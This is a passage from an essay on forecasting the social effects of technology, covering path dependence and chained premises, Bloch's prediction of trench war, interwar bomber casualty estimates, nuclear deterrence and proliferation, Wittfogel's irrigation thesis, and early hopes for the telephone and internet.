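The argument about profit also applies less well to institutions than to products, because nobody can buy a form of government and subsidise its first users. Page recounts Jacob Hacker's history of American health insurance as an example. During the Second World War, wage controls stopped firms from raising pay but not from offering benefits, so many competed for workers with health cover. Unions and employees came to expect it, and a health-care system that catered to employers grew up for reasons that had little to do with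 medical technology.

### States with no way back

Some early events decide everything that follows. In one of Page's urns, someone draws a ball and then removes the ball of the other colour, so every later draw repeats the first. In another, they remove the other ball only after the same colour has come up three times in a row, which takes seven draws on average. The results look like coin tosses until then, and every later draw is that same colour.

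A single irreversible state makes an endpoint easier to predict. If a society under B could never return to A, every society would end up in B, and only the date would be uncertain. (About a third would still be under A after five decades, since 0.8⁵ is 0.33.) Prediction is harder when there are two or more such states. Suppose a society under A moves each decade to B with probability 0.2 or to C with probability 0.1, and can never leave either. Its first move determines its endpoint, which will be B two times out of three and C one time out of three.

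Human extinction, which some writers fear AI could cause, would be strictly irreversible. Political arrangements rarely are, although Pierson (2000) argues that some courses of action become almost impossible to reverse once a country has begun them. A change that is almost irreversible may be enough to make the Ergodic Theorem useless for forecasting. If the chance of returning from B to A were one in a thousand each decade, the theorem would still apply, but the average wait would be 10,000 years.

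### Chains of premises and alternative routes

The rules of each process so far have been known. Forecasters usually have to argue for the rules one premise at a time, and each premise adds doubt, as in the earlier example with three premises. If five independent premises each have a 0.8 chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

However, there may be more than one way to reach the outcome. With three independent routes, each made up of five such steps, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.67³, or 0.70. In *Technology Forecasting*, the writer Gwern Branwen warns against counting only one route. Engineers can try another design when one fails, but critics often find a weak step in a single design and conclude that nobody will ever make the technology work. People learned to fly with balloons, propellers, jets and rockets, none of which works like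 a bird's wing. The managers of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, pursued several ways of making the bomb material in parallel because each faced formidable obstacles. Branwen accepts a pessimistic argument from a chain of steps if a law of physics rules out the goal, or if every design depends on the same difficult step.

This advice suits forecasts of whether anyone can build a technology, but it needs more care in forecasts about society, because different routes may lead to different outcomes. Fewer routes lead to a more detailed endpoint. For example, three ways of automating most jobs would all fulfil the forecast "machines will do most jobs", but they may not all fulfil it if the forecast adds "and everyone will share the proceeds".

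Both calculations also assume independence, which is unlikely when the steps have causes in common. Suppose that rivalry between states is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that every step has a 0.95 chance of holding if rivalry is strong and 0.65 if it is weak. Each step still has an overall probability of 0.8, but the results change:

| How the steps are related | One route of five steps | At least one of three routes |
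|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| All affected by the same rivalry | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| All succeed or fail together | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A shared cause makes a single chain more likely to hold, because its steps tend to succeed together. But it also makes extra routes less valuable, because they tend to fail when the first one does. In the middle row, adding two routes raises the probability by 0.21, compared with 0.37 when everything is independent.

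The safest method is to estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have held, and then multiply these probabilities. In the rivalry example, the first step has a probability of 0.8. If the first four steps hold, the fifth has a probability of about 0.9, because four successes in a row are strong evidence that rivalry is intense. If a forecaster knows only that each step has a probability of 0.8 by itself, the probability of the whole chain could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8.

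### Telling the models apart

The most useful evidence would come from societies that started differently and then had access to the same technology. *Modeling, Measuring, and Distinguishing Path Dependence, Outcome Dependence, and Outcome Independence* (Jackson and Kollman, 2012) separates processes in which early conditions continue to matter from those in which only recent history does. Differences between the societies should shrink at a steady rate if the two-regime model fits, and persist if the urn model fits.

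Fifty years of data may not be enough to tell whether the endpoint depends on the path taken. In the slower version of the two-regime model, 86 per cent of the original gap remains after five decades, and a researcher could easily mistake it for a permanent difference. An absence of reversals can also mislead. If the chance of returning from regime B to A is 0.1 each decade, a run of twenty decades without a return would still occur 12 per cent of the time, so such a record would not prove that return is impossible.

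It therefore helps to look at causes as well as records. Page argues that researchers focus too much on whether a choice becomes more attractive as it spreads, and too little on whether it crowds out the alternatives. People can own both a typewriter and a video recorder, so the success of one doesn't hold back the other. But few people learn two keyboard layouts, so one layout's success does hold back others. Land, public money and political attention are limited in a similar way, so committing them to one project can rule out others for a long time.

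Industrial countries with very different histories all built railways, as one would expect if early events didn't matter to that outcome. But early choices of track width, or gauge, can last. A railway gains more from a particular gauge when more of its neighbours use it, as EH.Net's encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* explains. Russia and Spain still have large networks of track wider than the French standard, well over a century after choosing that width.

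## Weapons and war: trench fighting, bombers and nuclear arms

Keeping obsolete weapons is far more dangerous for a country than keeping an unusual railway gauge, which it can do for a century at little risk. So if competition makes a technology dominate, as Dafoe argues, deductions about society from the characteristics of weapons should be among the most reliable. Before 1914, a Polish banker concluded that rifles and artillery had made war between great powers impossible. In the 1930s, British officials predicted that bombers would kill hundreds of thousands of people within weeks. After 1945, several famous scientists and philosophers concluded that the atomic bomb would lead to either world government or ruin.

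### Bloch's deduction

Jan Bloch made his money in banking and railways, then spent eight years studying modern weapons. *Is War Now Impossible?* (1899) condensed the resulting six volumes for English readers. In the conversation that opens the book, he told the journalist W. T. Stead that his argument dealt with measurable material things, "not with moral considerations, which cannot be measured". He also limited his claim to a war between the great alliances of the day (Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy against France and Russia).

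Bloch began with firepower. A soldier could fire twelve times as many shots a minute as in 1870. The new bullets flew almost flat, so they could hit anyone between the rifle and its target, and the new smokeless powder did not give away the marksman's position. An ordinary shell burst into 240 pieces, compared with 30 at most in 1870. He cited a calculation that 100 men in a trench could disable 336 of 400 attackers crossing 300 yards of open ground.

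If so, nobody could fight in the open for long, and soldiers would have to dig in. "The spade will be as indispensable to a soldier as his rifle," he said. About ten million men would face each other across a strip of ground that no one could cross. Battles would last for days and settle nothing, and the war would go on for years.

The rest of the argument was economic. Bloch reckoned that feeding the soldiers would cost the five powers £1,460 million a year, more than all European wars from Waterloo to 1878 had cost together. Germany also depended on imported wheat, without which it would have lacked bread for 102 days in 1895. Bloch therefore expected hunger to decide the war and revolution to follow.

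Stead objected that all this assumed people would fight, in which case war was obviously possible. Bloch conceded the point. He meant that no great power could win such a war without destroying itself, and he expected governments to give war up because "no nation willingly commits suicide". Measurements of rifles could not support that premise, because it concerns the judgement of governments. Bloch admitted in his preface that war might still break out against the wishes of those who took part.

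### What happened in 1914–1918

| Bloch's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Firepower will stop attacks, and armies will dig in | Right on the Western Front from late 1914, but much less so in the east |
| The war will last for years | Right: it lasted four years and three months |
| Armies will not run out of ammunition | Wrong at first: the main armies ran short of shells in 1914 and 1915 |
| States will be unable to pay for the war or feed their people | Wrong for several years, then partly right |
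| Revolution will follow | Right in Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, wrong in Britain, France and Italy |
| Russia will endure the strain best | Wrong: it was the first great power to collapse |
| Governments will see that war is suicidal and avoid it | Wrong |

Bloch's military forecast was remarkably good. At the Somme in 1916, the two sides lost more than a million men killed, wounded, missing or captured in five months, according to Herrmann (2016) in *The Great War*, and the front moved only a few miles. But even the trench stalemate depended on more than the weapons. Armies in the east carried similar rifles and machine guns and still made large advances, partly because the front there was about twice as long and the troops on it were more thinly spread.

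His economic forecast was weaker. He had expected forced loans and paper money to make matters worse, but governments sustained four years of war by borrowing, printing money and rationing. Poor countries also kept fighting for years. According to a history text from Georgia Standards, the US state's school curriculum site, Russia and Bulgaria each fought for three years, and the Ottoman Empire kept up three and sometimes four fronts.

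Bloch had thought Russia the safest of the powers because it exported four million tons of grain a year. In early 1917, bread shortages in the capital helped to bring down the tsar. The country still grew a great deal of grain, but its railways and markets failed to get enough to the cities. Bloch had warned of this problem in Germany and mentioned it in Russia, but he gave more weight to the size of the harvest. He also expected any great war to start after the harvest, because he thought no statesman would risk calling up farm workers earlier. France and Germany mobilised on 1 August 1914, while farmers were still cutting their grain.

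Most of these errors concern people's willingness to bear hardship. Bloch had set moral considerations aside, yet he told Stead that the main deciding factor would be the civilian population's "capacity of endurance". He guessed that modern Europeans were too nervous and excitable to endure much. His deduction began with measured ranges and rates of fire but came to depend on this guess about national character, and Europeans endured several years longer than he expected.

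British officers had told Bloch that governments might not draw his conclusion. History Today's *The Man Who Predicted the Great War* describes his 1901 lecture to them in London, where Admiral Fremantle remarked that huge casualties had never stopped wars before. Others accepted that rifle fire had become deadly but inferred that attackers needed more artillery to suppress the defenders. Three years later, Japanese infantry suffered heavy losses in frontal attacks on Russian positions, but many of the attacks succeeded. The British observer Ian Hamilton concluded that such a war could be won, whereas the writer Basil Liddell Hart later cited the same war as proof that Bloch had been right. Both men had good information about the weapons but differed over how many lives a government would sacrifice.

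### How armies began to move again

Bloch believed that the strip between the trenches would remain impassable as long as both sides had modern weapons. In March 1918 the German army, with only a handful of tanks, broke through the British lines and advanced about forty miles in two weeks. Paier, in *The German Offensives, 1918*, attributes the early success mainly to infiltration tactics, in which small groups slipped past strongpoints and left them for later troops. The offensive then failed because of broken terrain and the lack of a clear objective. From August the Allies, who had learned similar lessons and had many more tanks, drove the Germans back until the armistice.

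The political scientist Stephen Biddle built a general theory on such cases in *Military Power* (2004). He argues that the outcome of a battle depends heavily on what he calls force employment, the doctrine and tactics with which an army uses its equipment. Troops who spread out, use cover and move while others fire at the enemy can survive weapons that would slaughter troops advancing in lines. A more lethal weapon therefore ruins an army that exposes itself but makes little difference to one that knows how to hide.

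Attackers gained far more ground in 1918 than in 1916, although rifles and machine guns were no less deadly. This is strong evidence against deducing the outcome of a battle from the weapons alone. But equipment had also improved. Gunners could hit targets more accurately without firing ranging shots first, and infantry carried light machine guns. This equipment helped the new tactics work, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two.

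Armies took years to learn how to fight under the new firepower, though a determinist could also fairly reply that it compelled every serious army to learn much the same tactics in the end. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, the new conditions did not automatically point to new methods, and hundreds of thousands died while commanders found them by trial and error. Some later armies did not learn these tactics. Biddle thinks skill became more important after 1900 because weapons became more lethal.

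Biddle (2023) has since applied the theory to Ukraine in *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine*, and finds a weaker case for a military revolution than many people assume. Both sides had changed their methods in ways that greatly reduced the effect of new equipment, according to a summary by SIWPS, his research institute at Columbia University. In the two years after he wrote, small attack drones came to cause a large share of the casualties, and by many estimates most of them. That makes his emphasis on continuity seem less justified, but the front still moved slowly, as he would have expected.

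### The air attack that Britain expected

Between the wars, many people in Britain believed that the next war would open with a "knock-out blow" from the air. *The Expected Attack*, by the official historian Richard Titmuss (1950), traces how this forecast developed. In 1937, the Air Staff thought Germany might drop as much as 3,500 tons of bombs in the first twenty-four hours. By early 1939, the Air Ministry expected an average of 700 tons a day for the first fortnight, mostly on London.

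To turn tons into casualties, officials used a multiplier. By the end of 1938, the Home Office was assuming that each ton would kill 24 people, seriously injure 24 and slightly injure another 24. The history blog Airminded, in *The expected holocaust* (2008), combines these figures with a sixty-day war, a length that another official committee had assumed in 1937:

(3,500 + 59 × 700) × 48 = 2,150,400

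The result is about 2.15 million casualties, half killed and half seriously wounded. (The post once calls the whole total "fatalities", but its own inputs contradict this.) The author admits that 700 tons a day for sixty days may be too high an assumption. However, the 1937 committee used an older multiplier of 50 casualties per ton and reached a similar estimate of 600,000 dead and 1.2 million injured, as Titmuss reports in *The Expected Consequences*.

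The actual figures are in another chapter of the official history, where Titmuss, in *Arithmetic of Stress*, compares forecast with event:

| | Reconstructed forecast for sixty days | United Kingdom, whole war |
|---|---|---|
| Tons of bombs | 44,800 | about 71,000 |
| Killed | 1.08 million | about 60,000 |
| Killed or seriously injured | 2.15 million | about 146,000 |
| Killed per ton | 24 | less than 1 overall, and 4 to 5 in night raids on large cities |

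More bombs fell on Britain than the reconstructed forecast assumes, though over more than five years instead of two months, and they killed about one-eighteenth as many people as forecast. For London, where officials had expected the worst, the expected weight of attack was also far too high, as piloted aircraft dropped less than 10,000 tons there in the entire war.

### Why the casualty forecast failed

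The multiplier was the worst input. The Air Staff had derived its figure of 50 casualties per ton of bombs from sixteen night raids on London in 1917 and 1918, which caused 1,088 casualties. One disaster at a printing works accounted for 123 of them. British anti-aircraft shells caused another 130, and 28 people were hurt or killed in a rush to a shelter. Excluding the casualties from the shells and the rush, and using the official air historian's higher estimate of the tonnage, lowers the rate from 52 to about 38. The rate for the whole country, including places less crowded than London, was only 16.

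By 1937, most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the number had come from. The Home Office then replaced it with an even higher one, based on raids on Barcelona in March 1938 in which 42 tons of bombs had reportedly caused 3,000 casualties. About six months after adopting the new number, the Home Office received figures for nearly all the raids on Barcelona during the Spanish Civil War, which averaged 17.2 casualties per ton. The rate in British cities in 1940 and 1941 was between 15 and 20, so the Home Office had a nearly accurate estimate in its files before the Second World War began. Titmuss could not establish whether all the relevant officials saw it.

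A fixed multiplier for casualties per ton was also wrong in principle, because once bombs start falling, some residents leave and others go to shelters, so each further ton falls on fewer people. During early 1941, the London region had about 20 casualties per ton in areas with more than forty people per acre, and 2.9 in areas with fewer than five. Bloch had made a similar calculation when he multiplied the losses of past wars by the improvement in rifles, although he did expect soldiers to dig trenches.

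Government measures probably lowered the toll, though Titmuss doesn't say by how much. Shelters spread the population out at night. About a million and a half people also left the cities in September 1939 under the government's plan to evacuate mothers and children. The expected attack did not come that month. Germany had built its air force largely to support its armies, and began its mass raids on London only a year later. By then it had bases in France and Belgium, much closer than the German bases the forecasters had assumed, but it still dropped far less than 700 tons a day on London.

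In 1932 the politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through", another premise that radar overturned. Airminded's *Facing Armageddon* explains that this was reasonable at the time because observers could usually detect aircraft only as they crossed the coast. By the late 1930s a bomber needed about ten minutes to fly from there to London, and fighters took most of that time to climb. The radar stations of 1939 could detect aircraft 120 miles out to sea, giving 30 to 40 minutes' warning. British fighters then inflicted such losses that the Germans switched to bombing by night, when each ton of bombs caused fewer casualties.

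Researchers found radar because the government feared bombers and paid people to look for a defence. Forecasters could have allowed for such a discovery, and the prediction about bombers was partly self-defeating because the fear of them led to the search. A forecast that treats a weapon's advantage as fixed leaves out the effort people will make to counter it.

Forecasters also misjudged morale. In 1938, eighteen psychiatrists advised the Ministry of Health that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, or three or four million cases in six months on the government's figures. The police asked for 17,000 regular troops to prevent panic and control the expected flight from London. British morale did not collapse. Morale was tested more harshly in Germany, where the Allies dropped more than a million tons of bombs and killed several hundred thousand civilians, yet the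 German government fought on until foreign armies had occupied most of the country.

The planners were too optimistic about housing. They underestimated how many houses a ton of bombs would damage and gave little thought to people who survived but had nowhere to live. For every civilian killed in the raids of autumn 1940, 35 were bombed out of their homes. By June 1941 bombing had made about 2.25 million people homeless at some point. The government, which had sent local authorities a million burial forms in April 1939, had not expected so many homeless people.

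### The effect of the fear in 1938

The forecast influenced events before anyone could check it. During the crisis over Czechoslovakia in September 1938, workmen dug trenches in London's parks as shelters and officials hastily announced evacuation plans, according to The National Archives' *Civil defence measures*. Britain and France then agreed at Munich that Germany could take the Czech borderlands. History Today's *The Spectre of the Bomber* names terror of bombing as one of the key influences on this policy of appeasement. Winston Churchill, in a passage that Titmuss quotes, later recalled that the government had to picture "ruin and slaughter in London" if it quarrelled with Hitler.

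Fear of bombing was one of several British motives for signing the Munich Agreement in 1938. The prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, also thought that the German-speaking minority in Czechoslovakia had a reasonable claim to self-determination, and most of the public badly wanted peace. The German air force was in no condition to deliver a knock-out blow that year. To the extent that fear of bombing did shape the decision, people's beliefs about the bomber affected the map of Europe more than its actual capabilities did.

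Those beliefs also produced plans for a new world order. In the early 1930s, many people on the British left wanted an international air force that would bomb any aggressor, and delegates to the World Disarmament Conference in Geneva seriously considered the idea. Some hoped the force would grow into a world state. The plan failed because few governments would think about giving up so much sovereignty.

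### Two deductions from the atomic bomb

In 1946, scientists applied the same reasoning to a weapon that really could destroy a city in a day. *One World or None*, a collection of essays by Albert Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer and other scientists, warned that there was no adequate defence against atomic bombs and that the United States could not keep the secret. In it, the physicists Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe estimated that a determined country could build a bomb in about five years. This was an excellent forecast of whether others could build the weapon, as the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

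Einstein went on to argue that nations would have to hand over control of their military power to a world authority. The philosopher Bertrand Russell agreed. In his 1950 essay *The Future of Mankind*, he predicted that unless something quite unforeseeable happened, by the end of the century human life would have ended, humanity would have returned to barbarism, or a single world government would have a monopoly of major weapons. None of the three had happened by 2000.

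Bernard Brodie, an American strategist, started from nearly the same characteristics in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946). He agreed that one bomb could wreck a city and that no defence would be good enough. But he reasoned that a government would not attack if it expected the victim to strike back in the same way. Having more bombs than the enemy would matter little once both sides had enough to destroy each other's cities. The military establishment had existed to win wars, he wrote, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them".

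Russell and Brodie agreed about the bomb itself, but Russell thought sovereign states would sooner or later fight with whatever weapons they had, while Brodie thought fear could restrain them indefinitely. Both conclusions were consistent with every technical claim in *One World or None*.

Brodie's forecast has done much better so far, but the technology didn't produce deterrence by itself. A threat to retaliate is worthless if a surprise attack can destroy the weapons that would carry it out. The analyst Albert Wohlstetter argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) that American bombers, crowded onto a few known bases, were vulnerable to such an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union helped create deterrence by spending heavily to put missiles in hardened silos and submarines, setting up a direct communications link in 1963, and later agreeing to limit their arsenals.

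### Why so few countries have the bomb

At a press conference in March 1963, President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There were four at the time. In 2026 there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

Kennedy was warning of what might happen if efforts to stop the spread failed. Governments then signed a partial test ban that August and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. But his pessimism was typical. Moeed Yusuf reviewed six decades of such forecasts in *Predicting Proliferation* (2009) and found that the bomb had consistently spread more slowly than most experts expected. Many of them had looked closely at which countries could build it and too little at which ones wanted to.

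Several countries have chosen not to build nuclear weapons or have given them up, which counts against Barnett and colleagues' use of these weapons as an example of a technology that nations can't refuse because it has no substitute. Germany, Japan, Canada and Sweden have all had the industry and scientists to build a bomb but haven't built one. South Africa built six and dismantled them. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up.

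Alliances account for some of this restraint. West Germany and Japan could rely on an American promise to defend them, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop secret weapons programmes. For these countries, a treaty served as a substitute for a bomb, which supports Drago's objection that substitutes depend partly on what people decide to create. The restraint may not last if a country stops trusting its protector, because it then has a new reason to arm.

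The effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is harder to measure. Almost every country has joined it, and inspections make secret programmes more difficult. But countries that did not want a bomb had the least reason to refuse, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined, built weapons in secret and announced its withdrawal in 2003. Simply comparing members with non-members would therefore overstate the treaty's effect. It probably had more effect on undecided countries, by assuring them that their neighbours were not building bombs either.

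### Why nobody has used one since 1945

Deterrence explains well why the United States and the Soviet Union never bombed each other. It explains less well why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, or the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, against opponents who could not retaliate. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that leaders gradually came to regard any use of these weapons as morally unthinkable. She finds that this feeling was weak in 1945, stronger during the Korean War, and strong enough by the 1991 war with Iraq that American leaders hardly considered a nuclear strike.

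There were also practical reasons for restraint. Guerrillas in a jungle made poor targets, and using nuclear weapons might have drawn in another nuclear power or encouraged more countries to acquire them. Public support for the taboo may also be shallower than Tannenwald suggests. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked samples of Americans about an imaginary attack on a terrorist laboratory. About a fifth preferred a nuclear strike when it was as likely to succeed as a conventional one, and about half did when it was twice as likely. Still, presidents who would have to give the order might feel the taboo more strongly than people answering a survey.

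Luck is the remaining explanation. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American warships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its captain wanted to fire the torpedo, but another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, dissuaded him. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

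The record since Nagasaki can't rule out a large role for luck. Suppose the chance of nuclear use were the same every year, which is certainly too simple:

| Chance of use each year | Chance of 81 years without use | Chance of at least one use in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 2% | 19% | 87% |
| 4% | 4% | 98% |

Eighty-one years without nuclear use in war are good evidence against an annual risk of 4 per cent, but they are quite compatible with a risk of 1 per cent, at which nuclear use in the next century would be more likely than not. A risk of that size could remain even if deterrence and the taboo against nuclear use are both real. So Russell may have been wrong mainly about the date, though the same could be said of almost any undated prediction of disaster.

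### What the determinist can still claim

The best evidence for determinism is about how armies fight and which weapons strong states acquire. France was a republic and Germany a monarchy, but firepower drove both armies into trenches. The five countries that became permanent members of the UN Security Council in 1945 all tested nuclear weapons within twenty years, and it made little difference whether their governments were communist or democratic. Competition between states plausibly explains this, though four of the five had seen at least one of the others succeed before testing their own.

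Bloch was arguably right, but too early. No two nuclear-armed states have fought an all-out war, although India and Pakistan have fought limited ones. Bloch's premise that no nation willingly commits suicide is far more persuasive when a war could destroy a nation within hours. In 1914, many leaders expected a short war and could ignore a banker who predicted slow starvation, but no leader can easily dismiss the destruction a hydrogen bomb would cause. If this argument is correct, weapons can eventually become so destructive that governments with very different institutions will all avoid fighting each other directly.

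However, a government that had trusted Bloch in 1899 would have waited half a century, through two world wars, to be proved right. Even now, the deduction supports only the claim that nuclear powers will try hard not to fight. Nobody in 1946 could have used it to predict whether there would be nine such powers or twenty-five. That number matters a great deal if each of them has a small chance of blundering every year.

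## Forms of government: irrigation, the telephone and the internet

Rivalry pushed communist and democratic governments to build the same bombs, but their constitutions remained different. Some writers have argued that other technologies do produce particular forms of government. The German-American historian Karl Wittfogel claimed in *Oriental Despotism* (1957) that large irrigation works lead to despotism. Early admirers of the telephone hoped it would strengthen democracy, and in the 1990s many people expected the internet to defeat censorship.

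### Wittfogel's deduction

Wittfogel wanted to explain why rulers in ancient Egypt, Mesopotamia, India and China had, as he saw it, more power over their subjects than European kings did. His answer was water:

1. Where rain is scarce, a large population can live off a river only if people build and maintain dams, canals and dykes.
2. Works on that scale need thousands of labourers at the right moment, and someone has to divide up the water.
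3. Only a central authority can organise this.
4. Officials who command the labour and the water can also tax, conscript and punish, and no other group is strong enough to resist them.
5. So these societies become despotisms.

He made an exception for places such as Japan, where farmers irrigated on a small scale and didn't need a common system.

The third step is the weakest. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the American political scientist Elinor Ostrom described farmers who had run shared canals for centuries without a despot. Eighty-four irrigators in Valencia met at a monastery in 1435 to approve rules for two canals. Farmers there took water in turn, elected their own officials and brought disputes to a weekly water court. The rules were easy to enforce because the farmer waiting for the next turn had good reason to watch the one who was finishing.

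Ostrom chose cases that had lasted, so they show that self-government is possible, not that it is common. Valencia's farmers ran their canals under medieval kings, Franco's dictatorship and the democracy that followed, so the form of national government may not depend on who manages the canals.

Wittfogel's timing is doubtful too. Archaeologists have found that states appeared centuries or even millennia before large irrigation works, and Turchin and colleagues' analysis of the Seshat databank did not support irrigation as a cause of large states. But irrigation could still have made states more autocratic, as Wittfogel claimed, even if it did not create them.

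### A statistical test of the irrigation theory

Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender (2017) tested that narrower claim in *Irrigation and Autocracy*. They used climate, soil and nearby water sources to calculate the share of each country's farmland where irrigation could more than double the harvest. This share is 0 in Britain and Denmark, 0.54 in Jordan and 1 in Egypt. They used it instead of the amount of land actually irrigated because strong autocrats may be better at building canals, while this share doesn't depend on what any government has done.

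Bentzen and colleagues measured democracy with polity2, an index that runs from −10 for full autocracy to +10 for full democracy. They found that countries whose farming depended on irrigation score about six points lower than countries whose farmers relied on rain. In a 2012 draft, they reported a raw gap of 9.7 points across 160 countries, which shrank to 5.8 when they compared countries on the same continent. Allowing for the margin of error, the smaller gap could be anywhere from roughly 3 to 9 points.

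Bentzen and colleagues doubt that Wittfogel had the right mechanism, and put more weight on landowners than on central rulers. Whoever holds the head of a canal controls the water supply of everyone downstream. A landlord who knows how much water a plot received can also estimate its harvest, and can punish a tenant who delivers less. In the Punjab in the early 1920s, districts with more canal irrigation tended to have more land farmed by tenants (a correlation of 0.58). The resulting elites had the means and the motive to resist democracy later. Bentzen and colleagues accept Ostrom's evidence but think self-governing irrigation systems tend to be short-lived, partly because a ruler can seize one by guarding the stretch nearest the river.

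This is about as good as evidence for a political effect of an ancient technology is likely to get, but it is still a poor basis for predicting how democratic any one country is. In the draft, irrigation potential alone accounts for 22.7 per cent of the variation in democracy scores, leaving 77.3 per cent unexplained. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 6 points. A forecaster who always guesses the average will have a typical error of 6 points, and one who uses irrigation potential will have a typical error of 6 × √0.773, or about 5.3. A 95 per cent range around the improved forecast would extend about 10 points either way, on a scale only 20 points long.

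The same figures are much better at predicting which of two countries is more democratic when the two differ greatly in irrigation potential. If the errors follow a bell curve, a country with no potential will be more democratic than one with full potential about nine times in ten. But only 10 countries in the draft's data have full potential and 44 have none, so the prediction is much less reliable for most pairs. The tendency is also weaker among former European colonies. The raw gap there is 6.5 points, compared with about 16 among countries that Europeans never colonised, and irrigation potential accounts for only 13 per cent of the variation among the former colonies.

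The authors' own example shows how little a tendency determines. They calculated that without its history of irrigation, Algeria, which scored 2 in 2010, would have been as democratic as Turkey, which scored 7. By 2018 Turkey's score had fallen to −4, below Algeria's, although neither country's rivers or soils had changed. India is one of Wittfogel's irrigation civilisations, yet it has been a democracy for nearly all the years since independence.

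Wingender went further when he told ScienceNordic that North African countries are less democratic than European ones "largely due to the kind of agriculture they've had historically". Irrigation may well be part of the reason, but the two regions also differ in oil wealth and colonial history. An average effect estimated across the world can't show how much each factor mattered in North Africa.

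Bentzen and colleagues think it implausible that Sweden would turn autocratic if its climate became like Egypt's, since it has strong democratic institutions and hardly depends on farming. On their account, irrigation mattered because it came early, before there were parliaments or courts to restrain whoever controlled the water. Predicting how canals would affect a society's government would therefore require knowing when the society built them, as well as how canals work.

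### Who foresaw the effects of the telephone

The telephone is a better test of forecasting because people wrote down their predictions about it. In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), the MIT political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool collected forecasts made between 1876 and the Second World War and compared them with what happened.

The people who best predicted how the telephone would develop were mostly those building the system, such as Alexander Graham Bell and Theodore Vail, who ran the early telephone company. In March 1878 Bell wrote to investors in London describing wires that would run from homes, shops and factories to a central office, where an operator could connect any two of them. He expected further wires to join the central offices of different cities. At the time most telephones came in pairs, joined by a private line. Bell reasoned partly from the gas and water pipes that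 already ran through large cities, which gave him a working model for selling a service to every building in a street. Pool concluded that good forecasters combined technical knowledge with an understanding of costs and customers.

Bell and Vail were also predicting their own behaviour. The letter was a business plan, and the men who believed it had the patents and money to carry it out. An outsider with the same knowledge would have found the prediction harder to make.

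Some people with technical and commercial knowledge still misjudged the telephone. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* recounts that William Orton, the president of Western Union, turned down an offer to buy Bell's patents for $100,000 in 1876 and is said to have called the telephone "an electrical toy". Western Union was the largest telegraph company in the United States and carried nearly twenty million messages that year. Elisha Gray, who almost beat Bell to the patent, had written a year earlier that the talking telegraph had no commercial value for the time being. Both men judged the telephone as a kind of telegraph, and the early instruments did work poorly for that purpose. Western Union entered the telephone business within about a year of Orton's refusal.

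Others misjudged what people would use the telephone for. Many expected it to carry concerts, plays and news to listeners at home. This was a reasonable deduction, and an entrepreneur in Budapest made it work. His telephone newspaper, founded in 1893, eventually had more than six thousand subscribers, who could hear stock prices and reports from parliament by day and music in the evening. Radio then did the same job more cheaply, and no one could have foreseen that rival by studying the telephone.

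Forecasts about society were the least accurate. Journalists and reformers predicted that the telephone would defeat crime, while police experts and the telephone companies made no such claim. Police officers did use it to call for help, but the reformers had considered only how it would help honest people, and bookmakers and bootleggers used it too.

### Opposite effects from one device

People also deduced contradictory effects from the telephone. Some argued from 1902 onwards that it made skyscrapers possible, because workers high above the street could do business without sending messengers down. Others argued that it made city centres less necessary, because offices no longer had to be near each other. The journalist Graham Rayman describes both claims and reports that the sociologist Claude Fischer thought neither effect could be proved. Pool thought the telephone had contributed to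 both.

Both arguments about how the telephone would change cities start from the fact that it lets people talk without meeting, but they differ on what had limited cities before. If the limit was the time messengers spent in lifts, the telephone would pack more people into the centre, but if it was the need to be within walking distance of customers, the telephone would spread them out. Both limits existed, and which mattered more depended on land prices, railways and the kind of business.

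Fischer complained more broadly that writers attribute a machine's qualities to its users. *Claude Fischer and Raymond Williams*, a commentary on his work, gives his example of the car. One writer might say that a fast machine speeds up life, but drivers, unlike train passengers, can also set out when they like and stop to enjoy the view. Even the best-informed forecasters, the telephone companies, missed one of the main uses of their own product. Fischer found that they spent decades discouraging social chat, which managers from the telegraph business considered a waste of the line, before they realised that it was a large part of what customers wanted.

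Early enthusiasts predicted that the telephone would further democracy and help grassroots organisers, according to a list Elon University drew from Pool's book. Party workers and campaigners in democracies did come to rely on it. But dictatorships installed telephones as well, and in East Germany the secret police listened in. The telephone made both organising and eavesdropping easier, and which effect mattered more depended on whether the police needed a warrant and whether anyone could refuse them one.

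### The argument that the internet would defeat censors

People had the same hope for the internet. A 1993 article in *Wired* described the network as "global" and "democratic" and called it the telephone network in its "most liberating" form. Lawrence Grossman, a former head of NBC News, argued in *The Electronic Republic* (1995) that new media were helping to give ordinary people a more direct role in government.

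In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996), the online rights campaigner John Perry Barlow told the world's governments, "You have no sovereignty where we gather." He named China, Singapore and the United States among those trying to police the network's borders, and predicted that they would fail. In March 2000, while arguing for a trade agreement, President Bill Clinton joked that China's attempt to control the internet was like trying to "nail Jell-O to the wall", but he conceded that trade would not guarantee political reform.

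The technical premise was sound. The internet breaks a message into packets that can travel by many routes, so there is no single exchange for a government to seize. To get from there to the defeat of censorship, Barlow and Clinton needed at least three more premises:

- **Firms** would be unable or unwilling to act as gatekeepers.
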